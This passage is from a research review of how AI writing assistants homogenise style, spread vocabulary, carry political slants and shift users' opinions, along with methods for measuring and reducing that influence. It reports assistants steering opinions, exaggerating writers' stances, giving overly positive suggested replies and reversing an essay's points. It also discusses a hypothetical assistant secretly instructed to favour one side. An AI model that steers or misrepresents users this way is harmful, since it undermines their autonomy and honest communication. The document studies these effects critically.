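In one part of the study, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,000 Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing, and the paper reports that rewriting reduced the variance of the scores by 21% to 50%. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these percentages sound larger than the change a reader would notice. A 50% fall in variance means that texts typically lie about 29% closer to the average, and a 21% fall means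 about 11% closer.

This result is causal, since the researchers compared the same texts before and after a model rewrote them. But the models were older, and no writer could reject their changes. In one exception, the variance rose by about a quarter when Llama corrected the grammar of research abstracts.

The rewritten texts largely kept their content, with 87% scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. But such scores may miss small changes that matter, as when Claude swapped benefits and drawbacks in the student's essay on self-driving cars.

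Sourati and colleagues also looked at real writing over time. After ChatGPT's release, complexity became less varied among Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts. For the stories and abstracts, months with more AI-written text also helped to predict later falls in variety. These findings are observational, so something else could have contributed. The abstracts had been growing more alike since before ChatGPT existed, though the trend steepened after its release.

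Rewriting also made it harder to tell what kind of person had written a text. Programs trained to guess authors' traits from their original writing did about 6 points worse on the rewritten versions. They more often took authors to be older, male and Democrats, even when the author was a Republican. Human readers might not make the same mistakes, though Röttger and colleagues found that AI drafts made writers seem richer and better educated.

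### ChatGPT's words in conversation

Someone who says "delve" in conversation has adopted the word, whereas someone who uses it in an email may just have accepted a suggestion. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted speech, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, with much more data in the 2026 version).

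Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour. They chose a mixture whose use had followed that of "delve" until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than this mixture predicted, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech, 13 of them clearly so.

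Yakura and colleagues describe the link to ChatGPT's release as causal. Their method is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, and the same analysis found no such rise at earlier dates. But the recordings can't show which speakers had used ChatGPT and which had picked up the word from colleagues or articles. The estimate also relies on the assumption that "delve" would have kept following the trend in the other words if ChatGPT had not been released.

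The experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence about individuals. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had told it to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

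The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot caused the difference. How long the effect lasts is unknown because everything took place in one session. People pick up each other's words all the time in conversation, and the effect there is about the same size, but it is new for so many people to be talking to the same few models.

Saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't change anyone's opinions, and the rise in the use of "delve" has already reversed. By the last months of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the level predicted without ChatGPT. Newer models use the word less, and many people now recognise it as a sign of AI and may avoid it. People can resist a habit once they know about it, but few of a model's political defaults are as easy to recognise as "delve".

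### Political defaults

*IssueBench* tested eight models from late 2024 by asking them in many different ways to write about 212 political issues, without saying which side to take. On 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of those 20.

All the models leaned clearly against the death penalty, while Democrats were almost evenly divided on it, so the models weren't simply copying Democrats. The results can't show what causes the slant. A model trained to be fair and kind may support same-sex marriage for that reason, without anyone intending it to agree with a party. The comparison also covers only 20 issues and relies on people who chose to answer a website's questions.

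A writer who states a view in the prompt usually gets text that supports it. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly negative texts on 93% of the issues when asked for negative ones, and mostly positive texts on 79% when asked for positive ones. But the more strongly the model favoured something by default, the harder it was to get a purely negative text about it. The model also often added an unrequested point for the other side.

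The models had very similar defaults in 2024, but GPT, Grok and DeepSeek differed clearly in the 2026 test on Swedish election issues. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted the neutral answers more.

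### Testing for even-handedness

Companies have commercial and political reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicised its efforts at political even-handedness as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against what it calls "woke AI". A government that demands neutrality must also define it, and has its own interest in how it is defined.

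Anthropic tests whether its models treat opposing political perspectives alike by giving them pairs of prompts that make requests on the same topic from each perspective. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

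OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses a different test, which checks ChatGPT's replies for signs of bias such as personal opinions, one-sided coverage and inflammatory language. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. The test excludes answers that use web search.

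Critics can fairly object that each company designed the test its own models did well on. Anthropic published its method, which lets others check it, and admits that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes. It also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers that Claude models had graded. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two sets of grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score may therefore depend partly on whether such pairs count as even-handed.

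Paired prompts can also miss bias in writing assistants. Suppose a model writes equally good letters for and against closing Mill Street when residents specify a side. It could get a perfect score on a paired test even if it supports the closure whenever someone asks for "a letter about Mill Street". A test of suggestions needs prompts that take no side, as in *IssueBench*, along with prompts from each side.

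Equal treatment is not always the right goal either. Most people would want a model to write differently about whether vaccines cause autism than about whether taxes should rise. Someone has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people with different politics will decide differently.

### When software avoids the subject

A company might try to avoid these arguments by suggesting nothing on sensitive subjects, as Google did with gendered pronouns in Gmail. That can be sensible, since it keeps Gmail from suggesting the wrong pronoun for someone, and users can easily type "him" or "her" themselves.

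When an assistant avoids a subject, some people are affected more than others. If it helps with letters about potholes but not with letters about police misconduct, the council will probably receive more polished letters about potholes. The harm also depends on the form of the suggestion. If an inline completion doesn't appear, the writer can keep typing, but an AI draft that leaves out police misconduct can look complete.

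Neutral wording can favour one side too. *IssueBench* found that Qwen, a Chinese model, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly critical. The researchers suggest that this difference may reflect where each model was developed. Someone who thinks the restrictions are censorship would find a balanced essay about their advantages and disadvantages too favourable. Someone who supports them could find the critical essays too harsh, so no way of writing about the subject would seem neutral to both.

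### Who gains from sounding alike

Shared conventions are useful, and people had them long before AI. A worker asking for leave can begin the email with "I hope this finds you well" without losing anything. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the writer's country became hardest to identify in the email to a manager, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only about 120 emails. Many writers would be glad to blend in when writing such an email, but a description of Diwali loses more if it sounds like everyone else's.

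People writing in a second language may gain the most. Yakura and colleagues note that language models help them communicate in formal English. The Indian participants accepted a larger share of suggestions than the Americans did. If readers look down on certain ways of writing, a tool that hides them may protect the writer from discrimination. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of removing clues to a writer's identity, although the same clues can help psychologists recognise depression.

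The protection may not last. Yakura and colleagues warn that once readers associate certain words with AI, they may take those words as a sign of low skill, which could stigmatize the people the tools had helped. Even if each writer benefits, only Indian writers have to adapt to a convention that American writers already follow.

Personalised suggestions could preserve more variety. Agarwal and colleagues propose that users upload samples of their writing, so that the assistant doesn't fall back on a Western style. The likely effect is easier to see by splitting variety into two parts, which add up exactly when measured as variances:

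overall variety = variety between writers + variety within each writer's own texts

An assistant that pulls everyone towards one style reduces the variety between writers. A personalised assistant could preserve that variety but reduce the variety within each person's writing, because it suggests more of what they have written before. If one resident always writes about noise and her neighbour about parking, the council will still hear about both, but neither resident will get a suggestion that makes her think about the bakery.

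None of these experiments followed people who used a personalised assistant for months, so this is a prediction. Much would depend on what the software learned. Software that copied a writer's greetings and her way of describing biryani would preserve her style without affecting her opinions. If it also learned her politics, it could give her better and better arguments for what she already thought. Opinions across the population could then stay varied even as each person met fewer reasons to change her mind.

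## How to measure the influence

An email company can measure how its suggested replies affect users by withholding them from a random group and comparing that group with the other users. Outside researchers can rarely do this, so they run their own experiments or collect and examine a product's suggestions.

### Estimating the effect

The simplest estimate is:

effect = average outcome with suggestions − average outcome without suggestions

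The outcome can be anything a researcher can measure numerically, such as the share of invitations people accept or their support for a policy. To keep the benefit of random assignment, the average for the group offered suggestions has to include everyone in that group, even people who ignored the suggestions.

Random groups can still start out with different opinions by chance. If the researcher asked for people's opinions beforehand, she can compare how much each group changed:

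effect = (average after − average before, with suggestions) − (average after − average before, without suggestions)

Suppose residents write to the council about closing Mill Street, and a randomly chosen half have an assistant that favours the closure. The table gives invented figures for their average support for the closure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
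| With suggestions | 52 | 57 | +5 |
| Without suggestions | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The final answers differ by 7 points, but the group with suggestions started 4 points higher. That group moved by 5 points. The people without suggestions also moved, by 2 points, perhaps because writing made them think about the traffic. The estimated effect of the suggestions is 5 − 2, or 3 points.

Subtracting earlier opinions can also make the estimate more precise. If answers are equally spread out at both times and their correlation is r, then:

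variance of the changes = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of the answers

If people's answers before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have 40% of the variance of the answers, so the researcher needs only 40% as many people for the same precision. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier answers makes the estimate less precise.

Researchers have to record people's opinions before showing them any suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues asked about these earlier opinions afterwards, and the answers had shifted, so subtracting them would have removed part of the effect. Being asked twice may also change people's answers, so Röttger and colleagues, in their persuasion experiment, had readers rate one proposition before and after reading an off-topic paragraph.

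Another problem with email is that people in the two groups may write to each other. Hohenstein and colleagues found that when one person used more smart replies, their partner wrote more positively too. If that happens between the groups, people without the buttons will also write more positively, and the comparison will understate the effect. A company could reduce this problem by switching the buttons on or off for whole workplaces.

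### Why acceptance is a poor guide

Comparing people who accept suggestions with people who don't can show a large effect where there is none. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the closure see a suggested sentence in favour of it, and nobody changes their mind. Sixty supporters and 20 opponents accept the sentence. Support is then 75% among those who accepted and 33% among those who didn't, a 42-point gap that the suggestion did not cause.

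In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their likely opinion. Dolan reports that attitudes also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, so they aren't an unaffected comparison group.

### Choosing a comparison group

What an experiment can show depends on what the comparison group gets instead of the suggestions.

| The comparison group | What the difference shows | What it leaves open |
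|---|---|---|
| Writes without help | The effect of the whole feature | Whether the arguments, their timing or the saved typing caused it |
| Reads the same arguments as static text | What presenting them as suggestions adds | What the arguments do by themselves |
| Gets suggestions with the opposite slant | How much the slant matters | How far either group moved from what it would have said alone |

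The best experiments use more than one of these comparison groups. Without the people who wrote alone, Jakesch and colleagues could have measured only the difference between users of their two opposing assistants, and couldn't have told whether both assistants had influenced people or only one had.

The promotion-email experiment by Kadoma and colleagues had a group who wrote without AI, but only people with an assistant answered the questions about control. The results therefore can't show whether either style of suggestion made people feel less in control than they would have felt writing alone.

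### Measuring changes in the text

Researchers often want to know how much of a suggestion ended up in what someone wrote. The simplest measure is word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity:

word overlap = number of different words in both texts ÷ number of different words in either text

"I can make it Thursday" and "Thursday works for me" mean nearly the same thing, but they share only one of their eight distinct words, so their word overlap score is 0.13. "I can't make it Thursday" is a refusal, but it shares four of six distinct words with the first message and scores 0.67.

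Sentence similarity works better for paraphrases. It represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with the student essays. Scores run from −1 to 1. But two texts about the same subject can score highly even if neither writer saw the other's text.

Sentiment measures score how positive or negative the language is. They can detect a positivity bias, but they are a poor guide to opinions, because angry letters for and against closing Mill Street would both count as negative.

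Topic shares measure what people write about, but they depend on how researchers sort the text. Bhat and colleagues had a language model name the topics in 30% of their data, grouped these into 20 by hand, and had a second model label the writing. From a manual check, they estimated that topics missing from the list made up only 4.7% of the data. But they left out passages without a specific topic, such as "social media is good for society", and so excluded some of the clearest statements of opinion. Both the positive and the critical assistant suggested text about friends and family, so a topic's share can stay the same while the argument about it reverses.

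A model can also classify the stance of a text. *IssueBench* compared a model's labels with 500 that people had assigned. The model's F1 score was 0.77, or 0.88 when texts entirely on one side and texts mostly on that side counted as the same. It almost never mistook one side for the other. Such a classifier would be good at detecting writers who switch sides, but less good at detecting mild opinions that become stronger, which is the change Röttger and colleagues found with ordinary assistants.

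The most direct way to measure expressed opinion is to have readers rate texts without knowing which ones involve AI. But ratings are expensive, and the team's main study needed 2.9 million of them. Privacy is another obstacle, since few people would let strangers read their private email for a study.

### Four measures of the same writing

A small experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read an O. Henry short story and complete two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. One task was to judge a character's decision to keep an appointment made twenty years earlier, and the AI suggestion for it was a complete answer. The other was to rewrite the final scene from the point of view of the character's friend, and the suggestion for it was a five-step outline.

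Everyone who got help with a task saw the same suggestion, so the researchers could also score the unaided texts for similarity to it. Those scores show how similar texts would be to the suggestion just because they were about the same story. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suggestions had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

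| Similarity to the suggestion | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure (words and their grammatical roles) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

Word overlap rose significantly and similarity in meaning did not, but the increases were nearly the same size (0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations), so this doesn't show that people borrowed the AI's words without its ideas. Testing four measures also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance cutoff by four, to 0.0125, and only sentiment would pass. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory.

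The measures may also have missed some influence. Of the 23 people who had the outline, 22 said they used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who had the complete answer. But word overlap and structural similarity rose significantly only with the complete answer. A writer can follow all five steps of an outline while using few of its words. The experiment can't show whether the type of help or the type of task caused the difference, because the two always varied together.

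### Auditing a product from outside

Outside researchers can test a product by giving it messages they have chosen. Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) did this in *EnronSR*, using emails from the energy company Enron that became public after a US government legal case. In May 2022 they set up Gmail accounts for 150 former Enron employees, sent old messages to those accounts in the original order and recorded the smart replies Gmail suggested. They could then compare the suggestions with what the employees had written about two decades earlier.

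Among the 3,406 emails that had both Gmail suggestions and an employee's reply, 81% of the suggestions were positive, and the employees' replies were negative about twice as often as the suggestions. For example, one employee had replied, "I do not want my name in the article," to an email for which Gmail suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." Three different sentiment tools gave similar results.

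This is good evidence of a positivity bias in the suggestions, despite Google's rule for adding refusals. But nobody in the study was choosing a reply, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions influenced anyone. Gmail also suggested no replies for 64% of the emails that employees had answered, and those emails are missing from the comparison.

Shay and colleagues found that the time of day and the sender of their emails didn't affect the results, but the amount of past email in the account did. An audit with new accounts could therefore miss what regular users see. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Google was testing different versions on different accounts. Gmail's suggestions have changed considerably since 2022.

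Another method is to send a model many prompts that differ in only one respect. *IssueBench* combines 3,916 templates from real requests, including spelling mistakes such as "write me a poeem about", with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 issues, making 2.49 million prompts. In a test on a sample of the neutral prompts, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance at least half the time on 180 issues. That stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them and leaned to one side on 111. Using so many templates makes it unlikely that the result depends on one oddly worded request.

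Auditors can test features built into phones in a similar way. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's automatic summaries on generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the auditors got access through Apple's tools for app developers. AppleInsider points out that real messages may be less ambiguous than the ones the auditors made up. An auditor of smart replies could send the same invitation under different names and compare the suggested replies.

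Auditors who use developer access may not see what users see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, treats the web and developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as separate conditions for this reason. The researchers sent paired requests a fraction of a second apart so that changes in search results were less likely to affect the comparison. The difference between what auditors and users see could be larger for a writing feature that adds hidden instructions and details from the user's email to the prompt.

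None of these audits can replace a company's own records. The company knows which suggestions each person saw and can withhold them at random. But according to Shay and colleagues, the main measure of success for such tools has been how many suggestions people use. Outside researchers could design the comparison without reading anyone's messages if the company calculated the results and gave them only group averages.

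### How small effects add up

The total effect of a suggestion tool depends on how many people it reaches:

total change = number of users × share affected by the feature × average effect on them

Suppose an email service has 100 million users, and each month 10% of them answer one invitation for which the software offers reply buttons. If the buttons raise the acceptance rate by half a percentage point, people accept 50,000 more invitations a month, though hardly anyone would notice a change in their own inbox. (All these figures are invented.)

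Multiplying the estimated effect by the number of users also multiplies its uncertainty. If the company estimated the effect by comparing 40,000 people with buttons and 40,000 without, the plausible range might be −0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The monthly total could then be from 10,000 fewer acceptances to 110,000 more.

The calculation also assumes that the people in the experiment are like the other users, and that the effect doesn't depend on how many people have the buttons. If many people have them, hosts may learn that a suggested "yes" means little and start asking guests to confirm. A yearly total of 600,000 further assumes that the buttons work as well in the twelfth month as in the first. Adding up changes in opinion is riskier, because repeated small shifts in the same person may fade instead of accumulating.

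Röttger and colleagues note that people now make tens of billions of requests for AI writing help each month. Even at that scale, opposite changes can cancel out in the average, as when supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme.

Effects this small are very hard for outside researchers to detect. If about three-quarters of people would accept an invitation anyway, an experiment needs roughly 120,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-percentage-point rise. The writing experiments had one or two thousand participants in total. An email company with 100 million users could run the larger experiment by removing the buttons for a small fraction of them.

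## What reduces the influence

Warning people that suggestions may influence them is the easiest remedy, but neither of the two teams that tried it found that it helped. Changes to the model or the interface look more promising. But most of the evidence on interfaces comes from brainstorming, and the changes that worked often required more effort from writers or made the text less appealing to them.

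### Warnings

In their second experiment with biased assistants, which covered the death penalty, fracking and two other issues, Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci said the team was "very surprised", because similar interventions had worked against misinformation.

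A warning about misinformation is easier to act on than a warning about an opinionated assistant. A reader who learns that a claim is false can discard it, but an opinionated assistant can influence people with reasonable arguments. A writer who knows that her assistant opposes the death penalty may still find its point about cruel punishment a good one. The bias is partly in what the assistant leaves out, and a warning doesn't supply the missing arguments. If biased scanning explains the shift, one side's arguments will still come to mind more easily when she answers the survey. To correct for the influence after a debriefing, she would also need to know how far her view had moved.

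Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about ordinary assistants on 669 new writers. The writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. One version said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, another said that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and a third said both. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the three versions significantly changed either figure.

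Only about 150 to 190 writers got each version, so by a rough calculation the comparisons were uncertain by at least 5 percentage points either way. The warnings could have had a small effect that the study missed.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. Better timing is probably not enough, because the pop-ups in the British study appeared just before the decisions they were meant to influence. Those pop-ups described AI writing in general, so writers still had to work out whether the paragraph in front of them exaggerated their views.

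A more specific warning might work better. When the software suggests a sentence in favour of standardised testing, it could display a note beside it: "This is an argument for testing. Critics reply that richer families can pay for tutoring." Researchers could compare this note with a label that reads only "This assistant favours testing." If biased scanning is the main cause, the counterargument should reduce the shift more than the label does. But the software would first have to detect its own slant, and writers might stop reading notes that appear beside every sentence.

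### Showing writers what they have borrowed

Software can also show writers how AI has affected their text. Welzel and Vincent built an editor in which people paste any AI output they have consulted. As they write, bars in a sidebar show how closely the draft matches that output.

Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to make the bars go down, and another noticed a bar jump after pasting something in. A third concluded from the display that "I could rely more on it". So the same information can encourage one writer to use less AI text and another to use more. Welzel and Vincent accept this because they want to help people choose how much to rely on AI, and they warn against treating low similarity as a sign of good writing. A writer could also lower some of the bars by rewording a suggested argument while keeping it in her essay.

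*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested an interface that shows where AI output follows the consensus. Most of the 16 participants said it had changed how they thought about AI-generated content, and one planned to look at responses "from the lens of consensus". The only participant who preferred the standard AI wanted to see the consensus but didn't want the software to steer away from it automatically. The comments show that people can become more aware of the problem, but since the warnings failed, the comments are weak evidence that people would write differently.

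### Changing what the model writes

If writers approve whatever the model gives them, developers could try to make its text more faithful. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to do this with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on AI text's tendency to make writers seem more extreme, and had the models work from writers' lists of reasons, the input that had produced the largest effect.

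The simpler method added 113 words to the model's instructions. These explained that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, then asked the model not to distort the writer's stance. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on the 100-point scale without the added instructions and 6.2 points more extreme with them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and even if it is real, most of the effect remained.

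The other method, reranking, has the model write several paragraphs and shows the writer only one of them. It works as follows:

1. The researchers trained one model to predict what stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from a writer's list of reasons, what stance they would see in the paragraph she would write herself.
2. When a writer asked for a paragraph, the AI wrote two sets of five candidates.
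3. The software compared the predicted strength of each candidate with the predicted strength of the writer's own paragraph.
4. It showed her the candidate with the lowest penalty.

Strength here means distance from 50, the middle of the scale. The calculation is:

extra strength = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|

penalty = weight × |extra strength|

The weight is 0.688 if the candidate is stronger than the writer's own text and 0.448 otherwise. These figures come from the main study, in which more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. The table shows three invented candidates for a case where the software predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70.

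| Candidate's predicted stance | Extra strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | +15 | 10.3 |
| 76 | +6 | 4.1 |
| 62 | −8 | 3.6 |

The writer sees the third candidate, although the second is closer to her in strength. The formula also ignores which side a paragraph takes. A candidate at 30 is as far from the middle as the writer's 70, so it would get no penalty for arguing the opposite case. Such candidates should be rare when the model has her reasons, but a commercial version would need a rule against them.

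Reranking cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4 on average, but the correction for any one writer could be poor. In tests, the model that predicted how a writer's own paragraph would come across was off by an average of 9.3 points, more than the original 7.4-point distortion.

Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also removed about 27% of the AI's boost to how confident and clear writers seemed, and 17% of its boost to how knowledgeable they seemed. Side effects were generally larger for the reader impressions more closely correlated with extremity.

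Blunt wording is both clearer and more extreme, so making suggestions less extreme also makes them less clear. Software that picks "I think the closure might be bad for the bakery" over "The closure will ruin the bakery" chooses a milder sentence that is also somewhat less clear.

But the trade-off may not be as strict as this result suggests. The correlation between seeming extreme and seeming clear was 0.52, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in clarity unexplained by extremity, so some paragraphs must be both clear and mild, such as one that says plainly, "I'm slightly against the closure." The reranking software scored only stance, so it did not select for such paragraphs. A better version could discard candidates that misstate the writer's position and then choose the clearest of the rest. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether future work can resolve the trade-off.

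Changing a model's instructions can work better when those instructions caused the problem. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traced a pro-life slant in contextual claims written by Grok to one of the model's guidelines. The researchers generated claims with different guidelines left out, and without that one the slant was no longer statistically significant. In the British study, the researchers had not told the models to exaggerate, so there was no such instruction to remove. The tendency probably came from training, and a short request did little to reduce it.

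Personalisation, another possible fix, may increase people's reliance on AI. In the experiment in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), some participants had an assistant that used passages they had highlighted while reading. They relied on AI more than participants with the standard version (0.92 compared with 0.71 on the researchers' measure), edited less actively and felt less autonomy and ownership. They did not rate the assistant's performance significantly higher. Suggestions based on a writer's highlights may fit her interests better, so she may check them less.

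### Letting the writer go first

Writers who have already worked out what they think should need an AI's ideas less. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to save at least three ideas of their own first.

People who started without the AI had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's, and they felt more autonomy and ownership. They also came up with more ideas on average. The overlap was lower partly because the AI could not have influenced ideas that people saved before seeing it. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking alone first makes people more independent once they see the AI.

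Other experiments suggest that answering first doesn't give much protection. Everyone in the British study wrote a paragraph before seeing the AI's, and most still preferred the AI's version. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people gave their own answer before seeing the model's on every trial, yet their answers gradually took on its bias. Going first gives a writer a record of what she thought, as Naaman's habit of writing down his ideas does for him, but she still has to go back to that record and prefer it to the AI's suggestion.

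AI help can be less useful if it comes too late. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), teams had access to AI at different stages of a creative task. Raters scored the creativity of their proposals at 4.88 on average when teams had AI while searching for ideas, 4.52 when they had it only while selecting among them, and 4.39 when they had none. Teams with AI throughout did as well as those with early access. This fits the approach Qin and colleagues tested, in which the AI arrived after a few minutes of independent thought but while people were still looking for ideas. A tool that waited until the writer had settled on her arguments would probably influence them less, but it would also be less useful.

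### Sidebars and second opinions

Bhat and colleagues propose showing inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the writer's topic or opinion would appear less often, and in a sidebar. The software would also offer alternatives and show how each would change the surrounding text. They base these proposals on their finding that a suggestion at the cursor interrupts people who have paused to think, but they have not tested the proposals.

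*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a design that goes further by hiding the suggestion until the writer clicks to see it. When she pauses, a small tag appears, and it fades if she keeps typing. If she clicks it, she sees a brief acknowledgement of what she seems to be doing, followed by a suggestion in the form of a question. Ordinary inline completions, by contrast, appear whether or not people want them, and Dolan's account suggests that seeing a suggestion may be enough to shift their attitudes.

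In an experiment on offering more than one source of help, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed the essays of 247 people who wrote alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people had both, each assistant had its own role. For argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

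The researchers measured how similar different people's ideas were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. Only the increase with one assistant was statistically significant. But the difference between one assistant and two was not significant (p = 0.065), so the evidence that the second assistant helped is only suggestive. The experiment also can't show whether any benefit came from the extra assistant or from the specialised roles, since the single assistant had no such role.

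More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one. The researchers had told ChatGPT to suggest counterarguments, and one participant complained that it "just kept suggesting counterarguments". Writers need counterarguments when their other suggestions all favour one side, but they may turn off the assistant that provides them.

Offering several options doesn't guarantee a balanced result. When Møller and colleagues' discussion site offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, people chose agreement more than twice as often as disagreement. Varied options remove some of the software's influence, but people's own preferences still affect what they choose.

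### Asking instead of answering

An assistant that asks questions leaves the writer to produce the text. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas. The AI asked one group questions, offered a second group suggestions, and rewrote the ideas of a third. A fourth group used an unmodified chatbot, and a fifth had no AI. The table gives the average results.

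| Type of help | Quality (expert ratings) | Variety of ideas | Ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Unmodified chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Being asked questions by the AI and having it rewrite ideas both significantly improved quality compared with no AI. Rewriting made people's ideas more alike and left them feeling less ownership. Questions avoided most of this but took more mental effort than rewriting, about as much as working without AI. In the 20 conversations of each type that the researchers examined, 90% of people in the rewriting group accepted the AI's version without developing it further, while everyone answering questions developed their idea substantially or added something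 new.

In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. Questions again improved quality and gave people a stronger sense of ownership than rewriting did. The result for variety was less consistent. Questions led to more varied ideas than a single AI rewrite, but not significantly more than when the AI rewrote ideas over several steps. People using the unmodified chatbot had more varied ideas than people answering questions.

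Neither experiment measured opinions, and questions can steer people too. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls. The AI pointed out that the cameras work in low light and infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a security system. That was helpful, but the new direction came from the AI. Asking someone writing about Mill Street "Who would the closure affect?" would steer them little, but "How would less noise improve your life?" would steer them a good deal more. Researchers could test whether questions protect people's opinions by repeating the co-writing experiments with an assistant that asks slanted questions instead of suggesting slanted sentences.

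### What the EU's ban covers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of several conditions in Article 5, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. The table gives a rough judgement of how these conditions apply to writing assistants.

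| Condition | Assistant secretly told to favour one side | Ordinary assistant with an unplanned slant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Possible | Hard to show |
| Causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Possible | Hard to show |
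| Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Only in serious cases | Unlikely in most cases |

Suggestions are visible, so they are not subliminal in the usual sense, even if people don't notice their effect. A hidden instruction to favour one side looks much more like deception. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy, and a hidden instruction is not open.

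The later conditions are harder to meet. In the co-writing experiments, survey answers shifted moderately, whereas a breach of the Act requires a changed decision and significant harm. An insurer that secretly adjusted the reply buttons in its claims chat so that people accepted low settlements would come much closer to breaking the law than an email service whose suggestions are too cheerful. The harm can fall on a group or on someone other than the user, so deliberately biasing suggestions during an election might qualify. A regulator would still have to show that the bias was likely to change what people did.

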